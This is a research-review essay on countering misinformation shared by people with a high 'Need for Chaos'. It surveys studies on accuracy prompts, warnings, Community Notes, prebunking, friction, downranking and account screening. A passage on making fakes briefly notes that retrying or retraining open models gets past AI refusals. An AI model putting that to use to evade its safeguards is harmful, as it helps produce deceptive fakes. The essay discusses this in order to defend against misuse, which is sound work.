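The best-known research on reminders, by Pennycook, Rand and four colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in 2021. MIT News' *A remedy for the spread of false news?* describes its main experiments. In one, Americans would consider sharing 37.4 per cent of the false headlines that suited their politics, but rated only 18.2 per cent of such headlines as accurate. In another, with 1,507 people, half first judged whether a single non-political headline was true. They said they would share 22 per cent of false political stories, compared with 28 per cent for the other half. Sharing of true stories hardly changed.

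In a further experiment, with 710 people, researchers examined why people share false headlines. When participants had to judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it, the proportion of false headlines they would share fell from about 30 per cent to 15 per cent. The researchers attributed this drop to inattention, which therefore accounted for about 15 of every 30 false headlines that people would originally have shared. People would have shared another 10 out of confusion, believing they were true, and about 5 deliberately, knowing they were false.

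The estimate of deliberate sharing, about 16 per cent, may be too low. Some people may have been too embarrassed to tell a researcher that a story was false and then immediately say they would share it, so those who held back were not necessarily just inattentive. The 16 per cent is also a proportion of headlines, not people, and a few people who share everything could account for much of it. It therefore can't be compared directly with the 14 per cent of Americans who say they share political information they doubt.

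### Later estimates of the effect

Later research found smaller effects. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, combined all 20 experiments their group had run between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. Reminders reduced willingness to share false headlines by 10 per cent, or about 3 points from 34 on a scale from 0 to 100. They had no clear effect on willingness to share true headlines.

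The same analysis found that reminders increased "sharing discernment", the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines, by 72 per cent. The gap was only about 5 points to begin with, so this was an increase of less than 4 points.

Reminders worked better on people who were older, more reflective and more attentive to the survey. They also reduced sharing most for the headlines that seemed least believable. Across 15 of the experiments, the correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of the reminder was −0.76. Reminders should therefore work less well on a realistic AI-generated photograph than on one with visible errors, such as a hand with six fingers. A person who stops to think about accuracy may still conclude that the realistic one is genuine.

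Party loyalty doesn't seem to prevent accuracy reminders from working. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* was a collaboration between researchers who had disagreed about whether reminders work on Republicans. They combined 21 studies, with 27,828 participants in total, and analysed them in 70 ways. Reminders improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in every analysis, although the effect of one type, asking people to judge a single headline, varied by party.

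On real platforms the effects are smaller still. In an experiment reported by Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) in *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Meta replaced some advertisements with accuracy reminders for a random selection of 33 million Facebook users. Among people who had shared misinformation the week before, those who saw a reminder were 2.6 per cent less likely to share any in the following hour, or about 6 fewer people in every 10,000. The researchers detected no effect over the full three weeks, during which people saw about three reminders on average.

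The academic members of the team ran a similar experiment on Twitter with 75,763 users, who saw about three reminders a day for at least eight days. Among active users who had recently shared links to unreliable sites or similar material, the probability of sharing low-quality content fell by 3.7 to 6.3 per cent. More frequent reminders may explain why this effect lasted longer than the one on Facebook, though the platforms and measures of misinformation also differed.

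These are real changes in behaviour, and advertising is a weak way to deliver a message because many people scroll past it. Even a small effect on millions of people can be worthwhile if it costs little. But the results are averages across everyone who shares misinformation. They would look much the same whether reminders worked slightly on most people, or fairly well on some and not at all on chaos-seekers.

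### A reminder tested by Need for Chaos

One experiment did divide people into three equal groups by their Need for Chaos, measured beforehand. For *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues surveyed Americans in May 2021. Their main analysis covered 785 Facebook or Twitter users who said they would share political news. As an accuracy reminder, half first judged the accuracy of one headline. Everyone then rated how likely they were to share a mix of true and false headlines, from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the reminder changed each group's ratings.

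| Need for Chaos | False headlines | True headlines | Gap between true and false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | −0.25 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| Middle third | −0.20 | −0.02 | +0.18 |
| Highest third | +0.21 | +0.12 | −0.09 |

The reminder clearly improved the gap only in the lowest third. In the highest third, the change was too small to distinguish from zero, and the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. This fits the idea that reminders depend on people caring about accuracy.

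But the result is fragile. The researchers tested many effects, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Two of the headlines classed as false were arguably exaggerated rather than false. Without them, the difference between the highest and lowest thirds shrank from 0.41 to 0.28 and was no longer significant.

The increase of 0.21 in willingness to share false headlines, which would suggest that reminders backfire on people who want chaos, wasn't significant in the main analysis. In a larger group of about 1,900 people, which included many who don't share political news, the reminder made the highest third more willing to share false headlines by 0.27, which was significant before correction. But they also became more willing to share true headlines, by 0.18, and they would have no obvious reason to do that if they were attracted to falsehood as such. The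 finding is worth replicating, but it isn't good evidence that chaos-seekers respond to a reminder by deliberately spreading falsehoods.

Most people in the highest third probably weren't in the High Chaos group, since even the highest estimate of that group's size is only 10 per cent of the public. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how that group would respond.

Careless answers could also produce this pattern, because people who aren't reading tend to score high on the scale and won't react to a reminder. Participants had to pass only one of two attention checks, which asked whether they agreed that the First World War came after the Second and that two is greater than one. Someone who agreed with everything would fail the first check, pass the second and stay in the survey. Participants also had to answer practice questions about a game correctly, which must have removed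 many careless people, though not necessarily all.

Age might also matter, since reminders work better on older people and high scorers tend to be young. The researchers adjusted for age differences in how much people share overall, but not in how they respond to reminders.

Strong partisans, by contrast, responded to the reminder about as well as other people. Participants also played a game with an apparently generous opponent, which was meant to make them feel warmer towards the other party. The game made them slightly warmer, but no less willing to share false news. Reducing hostility between the parties might therefore do little to stop the spread of falsehoods, at least when the reduction is this small.

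### The dispute over warnings and personality

Other research suggests that even an explicit warning fails to stop some people. In *Of Pandemics, Politics, and Personality*, Lawson and Kakkar (2022) studied conscientiousness, the trait of being orderly, reliable and able to control impulses. They ran eight studies with 4,642 participants, using true and false stories about COVID-19. Conservatives low in conscientiousness said they would share false stories considerably more than anyone else. Among liberals, conscientiousness made no difference.

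To find out why, the researchers measured factors including support for Trump, trust in the mainstream media, time spent on social media and the Need for Chaos. In their Scientific American article, *Personality Type, as well as Politics, Predicts Who Shares Fake News*, they write that these conservatives expressed a general desire for chaos, which may explain their sharing. The other factors were less strongly related to sharing. The study does not establish that the desire for chaos is the root cause, as Kakkar called it in The Duke Chronicle's *One’s tendency to share fake news is influenced by their personality* (2021), because the researchers measured that desire and did not change it. Something else, such as a general distrust of authority, could have produced both the desire for chaos and the sharing.

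Two of the studies tested warnings. In one, each false story had a "disputed" tag and each true story had a "supported" tag. The "supported" tag led people across the political spectrum to share more true stories, but the low-conscientiousness conservatives still shared more false ones than other people did. In the other study, the researchers told participants that a story they had chosen to share was inaccurate, then let them change their decision. The same group responded less to this warning than other people did.

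In *Conscientiousness Does Not Moderate the Association Between Political Ideology and Susceptibility*, Lin, Rand and Pennycook (2023) rejected the claim about personality after reanalysing the original data and running five new studies with 2,433 participants. According to R Street Institute's *Fake News and the People Who Share It*, they found that conservatives low in conscientiousness share more news of every kind, real or fake.

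This changes the meaning of the original result. Suppose one group would share 30 per cent of false stories and 40 per cent of true ones, while everyone else would share 15 per cent and 25 per cent. The group would share twice as many false stories, but it would favour true stories by the same 10 points as everyone else. Its members might like sharing things in general, rather than falsehoods in particular. That distinction matters less to a platform that wants to reduce misinformation than to a researcher who wants to explain why people share it, because the group would spread more misinformation either way.

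Kakkar and Lawson replied with *Resolving conflicting findings in misinformation research* (2024), which reanalysed 12 studies from both teams, covering 6,790 people. ISB's *What Drives Contradictory Results in Misinformation Research* (2025), an interview with Kakkar, says they ran 35 analyses. Conscientiousness weakened the link between conservatism and sharing false news when they measured conservatism by support for Trump in 2016 or warmth towards Republicans. With other measures, such as belief in God, the effect was weak, inconsistent or absent. The statistical method and the choice of stories also affected the result. Lawson and Kakkar had used topical stories about COVID-19, while the other team had used older political ones.

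The original claim about personality may therefore describe Republicans or Trump supporters at a particular time, but it isn't true of conservatives in general. The new analysis also may not answer the main objection, because it focused on how much false news people share, while Lin, Rand and Pennycook had pointed out that the same people also share more true news.

The argument was mainly about who shares false news, not how people react to corrections, so the warning results are a separate matter. But the objection does weaken the result for the "disputed" tag. A group that shares more of everything will also share more tagged falsehoods, even if the tag deters the same proportion of its members as of other people. The study with direct warnings is better evidence because it gave people a chance to change their minds and measured how often they did. Even in that study, a weaker response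 than other people's does not mean the warnings had no effect.

The link between the Need for Chaos and sharing rumours doesn't depend on this dispute either, because Petersen and colleagues found it in separate surveys. But the claim that people who want chaos resist warnings remains unsupported, because Lawson and Kakkar grouped people by personality and politics when they tested warnings, not by the Need for Chaos. Even if low-conscientiousness conservatives resist warnings and want chaos more than others do, the ones who resist may not be the ones who want chaos. Some may have ignored the warnings because they distrusted whoever gave them, and others because they weren't paying attention.

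### Corrections on real platforms

Field evidence on corrections is more encouraging than the evidence on reminders. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news*, Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel (2024) estimated that adding a Community Note to a Twitter post cut the post's subsequent reposts by almost half and made its author 80 per cent more likely to delete it.

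Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar estimate in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. After a note appeared, reposts were about 46 per cent lower than expected without one. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because a note often takes hours to collect enough ratings and most posts get most of their reposts early. The two figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the reposts had already happened by the time a typical note appeared.

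The delay before a fact-check appears would help someone who wants disorder. A fake picture of an explosion can frighten people for an afternoon, and a correction that evening won't undo the panic. The delay matters less for a rumour that people repeat for months, because later readers can see the correction.

Neither study identifies which people stopped reposting. In the earlier example of how labels might slow a post, chaos-seekers made up 5 per cent of viewers and about a third of sharers. If none of them reacted to a note, everyone else would have to cut their sharing by about 70 per cent for total sharing to fall by 46 per cent. A cut that large is possible, so the evidence from Community Notes is compatible with chaos-seekers ignoring notes completely.

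Deletions are easier to connect to a person, because only the author can delete a post. But authors may do so because they have learned that the post is false, are embarrassed, or expect it to stop earning them attention. An average increase in deletions also combines people like Mike Lee, who deleted his post of the crying child after Hurricane Helene, with people like Amy Kremer, who kept hers.

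Fact-checkers can't examine everything. Lin, Garro and colleagues cite an estimate that Facebook users posted 1.7 million pieces of content a minute in 2022, and point out that nobody can attach a fact-check to an encrypted message, because the platform can't read it. But they conclude that warnings and reduced distribution are largely effective once someone has identified a falsehood. Platforms often use both, however, so a drop in sharing may come partly from fewer people seeing the post.

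Chaos-seekers tend to distrust journalists, so the source of a warning may matter to them. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings attributed to AI worked better than any others among people with little trust in news organisations, but no better than the rest among people with high trust. The experiment did not group people by their Need for Chaos, and someone who wants to destroy institutions may not trust an AI company's software any more than a newspaper. Still, some people who seem indifferent to truth may instead distrust those who claim to know it, and a warning from a different source might reach them.

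### Teaching people about manipulation in advance

Prebunking prepares people for misinformation before they see it. It usually teaches them to recognise a manipulation technique, such as emotional language or a false choice between two options, so it can help with stories that nobody has checked yet. That would be useful against AI-generated fakes, because people can produce them faster than fact-checkers can examine them.

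van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tested this on Instagram with 806 users. People who had received the lesson were 21 percentage points better than others at identifying manipulation in a news headline, and the effect persisted for five months. An earlier experiment on YouTube found much less. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives its strongest result as Cohen's *h* of 0.13, which would move a group from 50 per cent correct to about 56 per cent.

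Both experiments measured whether people could recognise manipulation, not whether they would share it. The 2026 model's estimate of the effect on sharing therefore depends on the assumption that people who become less susceptible to misinformation also share proportionately less of it. This is reasonable for people who share things because they have been fooled, but it makes little sense for people who know a post is manipulative and like it for that reason. A lesson on how angry language helps a story spread might even teach them to spread misinformation more effectively.

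Michael Bang Petersen, one of the creators of the Need for Chaos scale, reports in *Empowering Audiences Through ‘Prebunking’* (2024) that people who distrust everything tend to share more misinformation, while people who trust others and accept that they may be wrong share and believe more reliable information. He therefore recommends teaching people that their intuitions can mislead them, instead of only teaching them to be critical. Chaos-seekers already distrust politicians, journalists and people in general, so a lesson that only encourages more distrust could suit them.

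No published test of prebunking appears to have compared people with high and low Need for Chaos. In an experiment with 1,004 people, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) compared five remedies, including prebunking, an accuracy reminder and a community note. They note that researchers often test such measures under ideal conditions, although real systems make mistakes. People who volunteer for a lesson or sit through a survey may also be more cooperative than the people a platform most needs to reach.

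### Can accuracy measures help people who don't care about accuracy?

There are reasons to expect fact-checks to have some effect on chaos-seekers, even though it seems almost true by definition that people who don't care about accuracy can't be influenced by information about it. The experiment by Calianos and colleagues fits the view that they can't be influenced, but it tested only an accuracy reminder, and it is weak evidence even that reminders don't work.

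Fact-checks may reduce some sharing because high scorers are also more likely to believe the rumours. If someone wants to hurt a politician and also thinks a story is true, a convincing fact-check removes the second reason for sharing it. That may be enough to stop someone who was only mildly tempted, but it can't stop someone who would have shared the story for the damage alone.

A correction can also make a rumour less useful to someone who wants to turn people against a politician, because fewer people will react if a note underneath says that the event never happened. Even a sharer with no interest in truth might then look for a better rumour. This wouldn't always work, because the deepfake of Nancy Pelosi lowered viewers' opinion of her even though they found it hard to believe. It also wouldn't work on someone who is satisfied if people argue about whether the picture is real.

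A fact-check can also damage the sharer's reputation. Petersen and colleagues think that people with a high Need for Chaos are often frustrated in their desire for status. If so, a public correction might hurt them more than it hurts other people, and they might delete the post to avoid looking foolish. But they might just as easily enjoy having provoked the fact-checkers, especially if they post anonymously or their followers admire them for it. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

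The strongest case for labels and notes is that they also reach chaos-seekers' followers, who may care about accuracy, so they can help even if the chaos-seekers don't change. An accuracy reminder shown only to the original sharer doesn't protect anyone else if that person ignores it. Platforms that want to limit the damage therefore have more reason to speed up corrections for everyone who sees a post than to keep reminding the people who posted it.

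## Measures that do not depend on caring about truth

An AI company can refuse to make a fake, and a platform can show one to fewer people, whether or not the person behind it cares about truth. Such measures therefore look more promising against chaos-seekers than fact-checks or accuracy reminders do. But their effect on chaos-seekers who share AI fakes is an inference, because no published test of them appears to have grouped people by their Need for Chaos, and most tests used ordinary news.

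### Making a fake

AI companies can train their models to refuse certain requests, such as one for a realistic picture of a politician under arrest. They can also monitor what people ask for and close the accounts of those who misuse the software.

Refusals work better when the company also closes the accounts of people who keep trying. Suppose a model refuses nine out of ten requests for a certain kind of fake, regardless of earlier attempts. Someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one fake, which may be all they need. If the company closes the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 27 per cent until the person opens another account.

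Monitoring is difficult because many requests look harmless. The X user who made one of the first viral posts of Trump kissing an aide used ChatGPT only to brighten a picture that was already circulating. The man who ran Britain Today recommended a different AI tool for each step, so a company monitoring any one tool would have seen only part of the work.

Openly available models limit what these measures can achieve. Anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, where the developer can't see the requests or close an account. People can also retrain such a model so that it no longer refuses requests. Restrictions on commercial services therefore mainly stop people who use whatever is easiest. That may include many people who want to cause chaos, since someone acting on a passing urge might not spend an evening installing software.

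Nobody seems to have measured how much refusals and account closures reduce the number of fakes in circulation. If chaos-seekers mostly share fakes that other people make, these measures affect them only by leaving fewer fakes to share, and chaos-seekers can still put a false caption on an old photograph.

### Adding a step before sharing

Friction is a design choice, such as an extra click, that slows people down. In *The case against efficiency*, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms have often sacrificed reflection for efficiency and should consider friction instead. Reflection may not help when someone shares a falsehood on purpose, but an extra click takes that person as much effort as anyone else.

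Requiring an extra click to share a tweet slightly reduces the sharing of false news. In *Curtailing False News, Amplifying Truth* (2023), Guriev, Henry and colleagues showed 3,501 American Twitter users two true and two false political tweets during the 2022 midterm campaign. With no intervention, 28 per cent shared a false tweet. Requiring an extra click reduced this by 3.6 percentage points, or about an eighth, and did not affect the sharing of true tweets. A message warning that a lot of false news circulates on social media reduced the sharing of false tweets by 11.5 points, and offering a fact-check reduced it by 13.6.

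The researchers then used a mathematical model of sharing to estimate why each measure worked. Changes in whether people believed the tweets explained almost none of the effect, even for fact-checks. The measures worked by making people think about their reputation as a reliable source and by making sharing more trouble. Only the extra trouble could deter a chaos-seeker who doesn't mind looking unreliable.

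Requiring more clicks to share a post may help. Henry, Zhuravskaya and Guriev (2022) found in *Checking and Sharing Alt-Facts* that each additional click substantially reduced the sharing of false statements among French Facebook users.

Facebook tested a stronger version, which Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) describe in *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*. When people tried to share a link that mentioned COVID-19, a notice gave them information about the website and asked whether they wanted to continue. People abandoned 46 per cent of these shares. About nine times out of ten, they did so by clicking elsewhere on the screen instead of pressing "Go back", so many may have just lost interest. Views of posts that fact-checkers had marked as false fell by 5.25 per cent overall and by 12.9 per cent for health links.

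The effect weakened with repetition. Among people who saw the notice at least ten times, the proportion of shares they abandoned fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth. If chaos-seekers share unusually often, they would get used to the notice sooner than most people.

Friction can also reduce the sharing of good and bad information equally. In October 2020, Twitter changed its retweet button to encourage people to add a comment before sharing. Ershov and Morales (2024), in *Sharing News Left and Right*, studied more than 160,000 tweets by American news outlets and found that the change significantly reduced sharing. According to Morales in Nieman Lab's *Can ❤️s change minds?* (2023), retweets fell by more than 15 per cent on average, and the drop was no larger for outlets where misinformation is common. Retweets fell by over 20 per cent for liberal outlets but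 only 5 per cent for conservative ones, because conservative users changed their behaviour less.

Everyone faced the same new button, so the groups must have reacted to it differently. Chaos-seekers could also react less than other people, in which case friction would mostly reduce what others post, and chaos-seekers would account for a larger share of the remaining posts.

A computer simulation in *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023) had a similar result. Friction alone reduced the number of posts without improving their quality, but a little friction combined with a lesson about the platform's standards improved quality. Such a lesson relies on people wanting to follow the standards. As of November 2025, it still needed testing in real-world conditions, according to the University of Copenhagen (2025).

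*Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) tested prompts on people who had already chosen to share disinformation. One prompt was meant to distract them, and another asked them to take another person's perspective. Depending on the prompt, between 66 and 78 per cent still shared the post. The drop from 100 per cent may overstate the prompts' effect, because everyone in the group began as a sharer and anyone who changed their mind for any reason lowered the figure.

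### Limiting how far a fake travels

A platform can rank a post lower, which leaves it online but shows it to fewer people, without any cooperation from the person who posted it. In the earlier example of a fake that spreads because 5 per cent of viewers are chaos-seekers, showing each share to 14 per cent fewer people would be enough to make the fake die out, even if nobody became less willing to share it. In a group where half the viewers are chaos-seekers, the cut would have to be 77 per cent.

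There is less evidence from real platforms. An earlier version of the study by Ershov and Morales also covered Facebook, which changed its feed during the 2020 election to make some content less visible. News sharing fell significantly, by amounts that varied with the outlets' factual accuracy and political slant.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* simulated the public debate on Italian Twitter with a chronological feed, which orders posts by time instead of letting an algorithm choose them. People's attention spread across more sources, and the audiences of different news outlets and politicians overlapped more. Prebunking and accuracy reminders had neither effect. The simulation covered news and politics in general, not misinformation. In a chronological feed, anyone can get more views by posting more often, which would help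 people who have many fakes to post.

Private messaging apps have no ranking to change, but they can limit forwarding. WhatsApp reported that its early limits cut total forwards worldwide by 25 per cent. In April 2020, it limited the most heavily forwarded messages to being forwarded to one chat at a time. The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reports the company's claim that the number of such messages fell by 70 per cent in two weeks. The figure doesn't show how many of those messages were false.

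A limit of one chat at a time still lets a patient person forward a message to 20 chats, one after another. *Don't Break the Chain* analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups that discuss Brazilian politics, and found that users could also easily bypass the restrictions. WhatsApp's "forwarded many times" flag was missing from 59 per cent of the duplicated content that should have carried it. An earlier Brazilian study, reported by Poynter (2019), found that a limit of five forwards did less to stop viral hoaxes than people had hoped. Forwarding limits probably work best on people who share out of habit, and a determined chaos-seeker can defeat them with a little effort.

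Platforms can also act against the accounts that post the most falsehoods. *Who knowingly shares false political information online?* cites research showing that a relatively small number of accounts produce most online misinformation. Suspending those accounts could remove much of it while leaving most users alone, and platforms wouldn't need to know why anyone had posted it. Many of the accounts may belong to partisans or people who want money, but suspending them would still leave chaos-seekers with less misinformation to share.

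Suspended users can return or move to another platform. The man in Pakistan who posted AI videos of the Iran war was running 31 hacked accounts, so losing one would have hardly affected him. In the survey by Littrell and colleagues, people who admitted sharing doubtful political information were also more likely to use Telegram, Truth Social and 8kun, a message board known for extremist content. Someone like that might still reach a small, eager audience on another platform after a ban cut them off from a larger one.

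### Changing the rewards

Littrell and colleagues propose taking away the social rewards for spreading falsehoods, for example by rethinking how likes and sharing work. Their survey gives some support, since people who felt powerful when posting were more likely to admit sharing information they doubted. But experiments suggest removing likes would not be enough.

In *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (2023), Globig, Holtz and colleagues had 288 people decide which of 100 true and false posts to share on a simulated platform. Participants saw either how many people liked or disliked their posts, how many trusted or distrusted them, or no reactions. The table shows the average gap between the proportions of true and false posts that they shared.

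| Reactions that participants saw | Gap between true and false posts |
|---|---|
| Likes or dislikes | 8.5 points |
| Trust or distrust | 18 points |
| None | 8.4 points |

Removing likes and dislikes made almost no difference, while adding trust and distrust buttons doubled the gap. But the experiment was brief, so it couldn't show what happens when people lose an audience that has applauded them for years. Trust buttons also depend on users wanting to be trusted, and a chaos-seeker might treat 500 "distrust" reactions as a sign of success.

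Hiding the number of likes and shares might not help either. Avram, Micallef and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Exposure to social engagement metrics increases vulnerability to misinformation* that these numbers make people more vulnerable to falsehoods. But *How many others have shared this?* (2022), an experiment with 628 Americans, found that showing the numbers increased the sharing of true news relative to false news. Another approach is to show how many people did not share something. *Impact of Social Reference Cues on Misinformation Sharing on Social Media* found that this could reduce the sharing of misinformation on Twitter when combined with warning labels. All three studies concern how numbers affect the audience, so they don't test whether people seeking chaos would post less if likes and shares were hidden.

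X made a smaller change in June 2024, when it stopped showing the public who had liked a post. *When “Likers” Go Private* (Chuai, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) examined 154,122 posts from before and after the change and found no detectable increase in likes for politicians, extremists and other accounts that people might be embarrassed to support in public. People could still see who liked their own posts, so they kept that reward. The result also suggests that embarrassment had kept few people from liking these accounts' posts, so measures that rely on it may do little.

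Money has a clearer effect on what people share. Alizadeh, Hoes and Gilardi (2023), in *Tokenization of social media engagements*, asked 1,501 Americans to imagine that platforms paid them in digital tokens for the reactions their posts received. This raised willingness to share misinformation by about 9 percentage points, or about 4 if people could also lose tokens for posting it. Willingness to share true news rose even more, so people seem to have wanted to post more of everything. Taking away advertising income should therefore reduce the number of fakes made for profit, but not those posted by unpaid chaos-seekers.

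### Addressing the grievance behind the motive

Petersen and colleagues doubt that fact-checks and small changes to platforms can solve the problem. They want politicians to address the frustrations they think create the Need for Chaos, by reducing economic and social inequality and making people feel represented. Arceneaux similarly told Science News that people should listen to those who feel cheated, even when those people seem to be doing well.

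The proposal to make fewer people feel pushed aside rests on the theory that this feeling turns a craving for status into a wish for disorder. If the theory is right, the change should reduce that wish, and with it the sharing of rumours. The survey that questioned the same people twice is consistent with this.

No trial has shown that such a policy reduces rumour-sharing, and the effect is likely to be small even if every step in the theory is correct. In the survey of white and Black Americans, people who worried one standard deviation less about losing their place in society scored 0.05 lower on the Need for Chaos scale, which is a fifth of a standard deviation. A full standard deviation on that scale went with a difference of about 10 points out of 100 in willingness to share rumours, so a fifth would go with about 2 points. To get even that reduction, a policy would have to make people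 a full standard deviation less worried about their status, which most governments would struggle to achieve.

Status is also partly relative. A policy that raises one group's status may make another group feel that its own is falling, and the theory holds that losses matter more than missed gains. Petersen and colleagues point out that chaos-seekers with different backgrounds are often political opponents, so no policy on racial equality, for example, is likely to satisfy them all. There are good reasons to reduce discrimination and poverty, but no one can promise that doing so would reduce online rumours.

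Researchers could test whether a job or housing programme changes people's Need for Chaos scores or what they post. If the programme has more applicants than places and chooses among them by lottery, they could give all applicants the Need for Chaos questionnaire before and after the programme, ask permission to see their posts, and compare those who won places with those who did not.

### Objections to suppression

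Suppressing chaos-seekers could make them angrier. Petersen and colleagues warn that silencing or ridiculing people deepens the sense of exclusion that drives them. This follows from their theory, and the game of catch experiment gives it a little support, since people scored slightly higher on need for chaos after others left them out. Nobody has tested whether suspending an account or deleting a post has the same effect.

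People who want attention can also treat a ban as a victory, posting a screenshot of the suspension notice on another platform as proof that they frightened the authorities. Ranking their posts lower avoids this because they get no notice to show off, and a forwarding limit that applies to everyone doesn't single them out. But people can't appeal against a lower ranking they don't know about, and anyone who discovers one has a legitimate grievance.

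The most serious objection is that these measures also restrict people who aren't trying to cause disorder. An AI company that refuses to depict politicians stops satirists as well as chaos-seekers. A platform that limits unverified videos during a riot will also limit genuine footage of police violence. Governments may be tempted to describe any inconvenient protest as chaos. Published rules, short time limits and a right of appeal would reduce these risks, though mainly in countries where somebody independent can enforce them.

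Heavy moderation can make people less informed. Hirshleifer, Naseem and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment on a social media platform in Pakistan during the pandemic. Some users had a version that checked posts in advance and either blocked misinformation or published it with a rebuttal. Daily users fell by 19 per cent. Because official information had spread more widely than misinformation on the platform, exposure to official information fell by 29 per cent more than exposure to misinformation.

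These drawbacks are easier to justify when the measures apply only to a few repeat offenders, or only for a few hours after an attack, than when they apply to everyone permanently.

### Why screening people would fail

If a platform used a personality test to identify the small group of people who want chaos and restrict them in advance, it would mostly restrict the wrong people. Suppose a test flags 90 per cent of people in the High Chaos group and only 10 per cent of everyone else, which would be very good for a personality test. The table shows what would happen if 100,000 users took it.

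| Users in the High Chaos group | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Flagged users who are in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 3% | 2,700 | 9,700 | 22% |
| 0.4% | 360 | 9,960 | 3.5% |

Even at the American survey estimate of 5 per cent, about two-thirds of the 14,000 flagged users would not be chaos-seekers. Many of the chaos-seekers might never share a fake. If one in five did, only 900 of the flagged users, or 6 per cent, would be chaos-seekers who share fakes.

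The results would also go out of date, because people's scores change. The correlation between repeat tests is about 0.7. If scores followed a bell curve, only about 40 per cent of the people in the top 5 per cent on the first test would still be there on the second. This figure is rough because real scores bunch near the bottom of the scale, and some of the movement comes from measurement error. Even so, a platform would be restricting many people for an attitude they no longer expressed.

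Anyone who knew the purpose of the test could pass it by disagreeing that society should burn. Honest people who were angry when they took it would fail, and restricting them could add to the exclusion that Petersen and colleagues blame for the problem. A record of repeated false posts is a fairer basis for action, because it is based on what someone has done, and they can challenge it.
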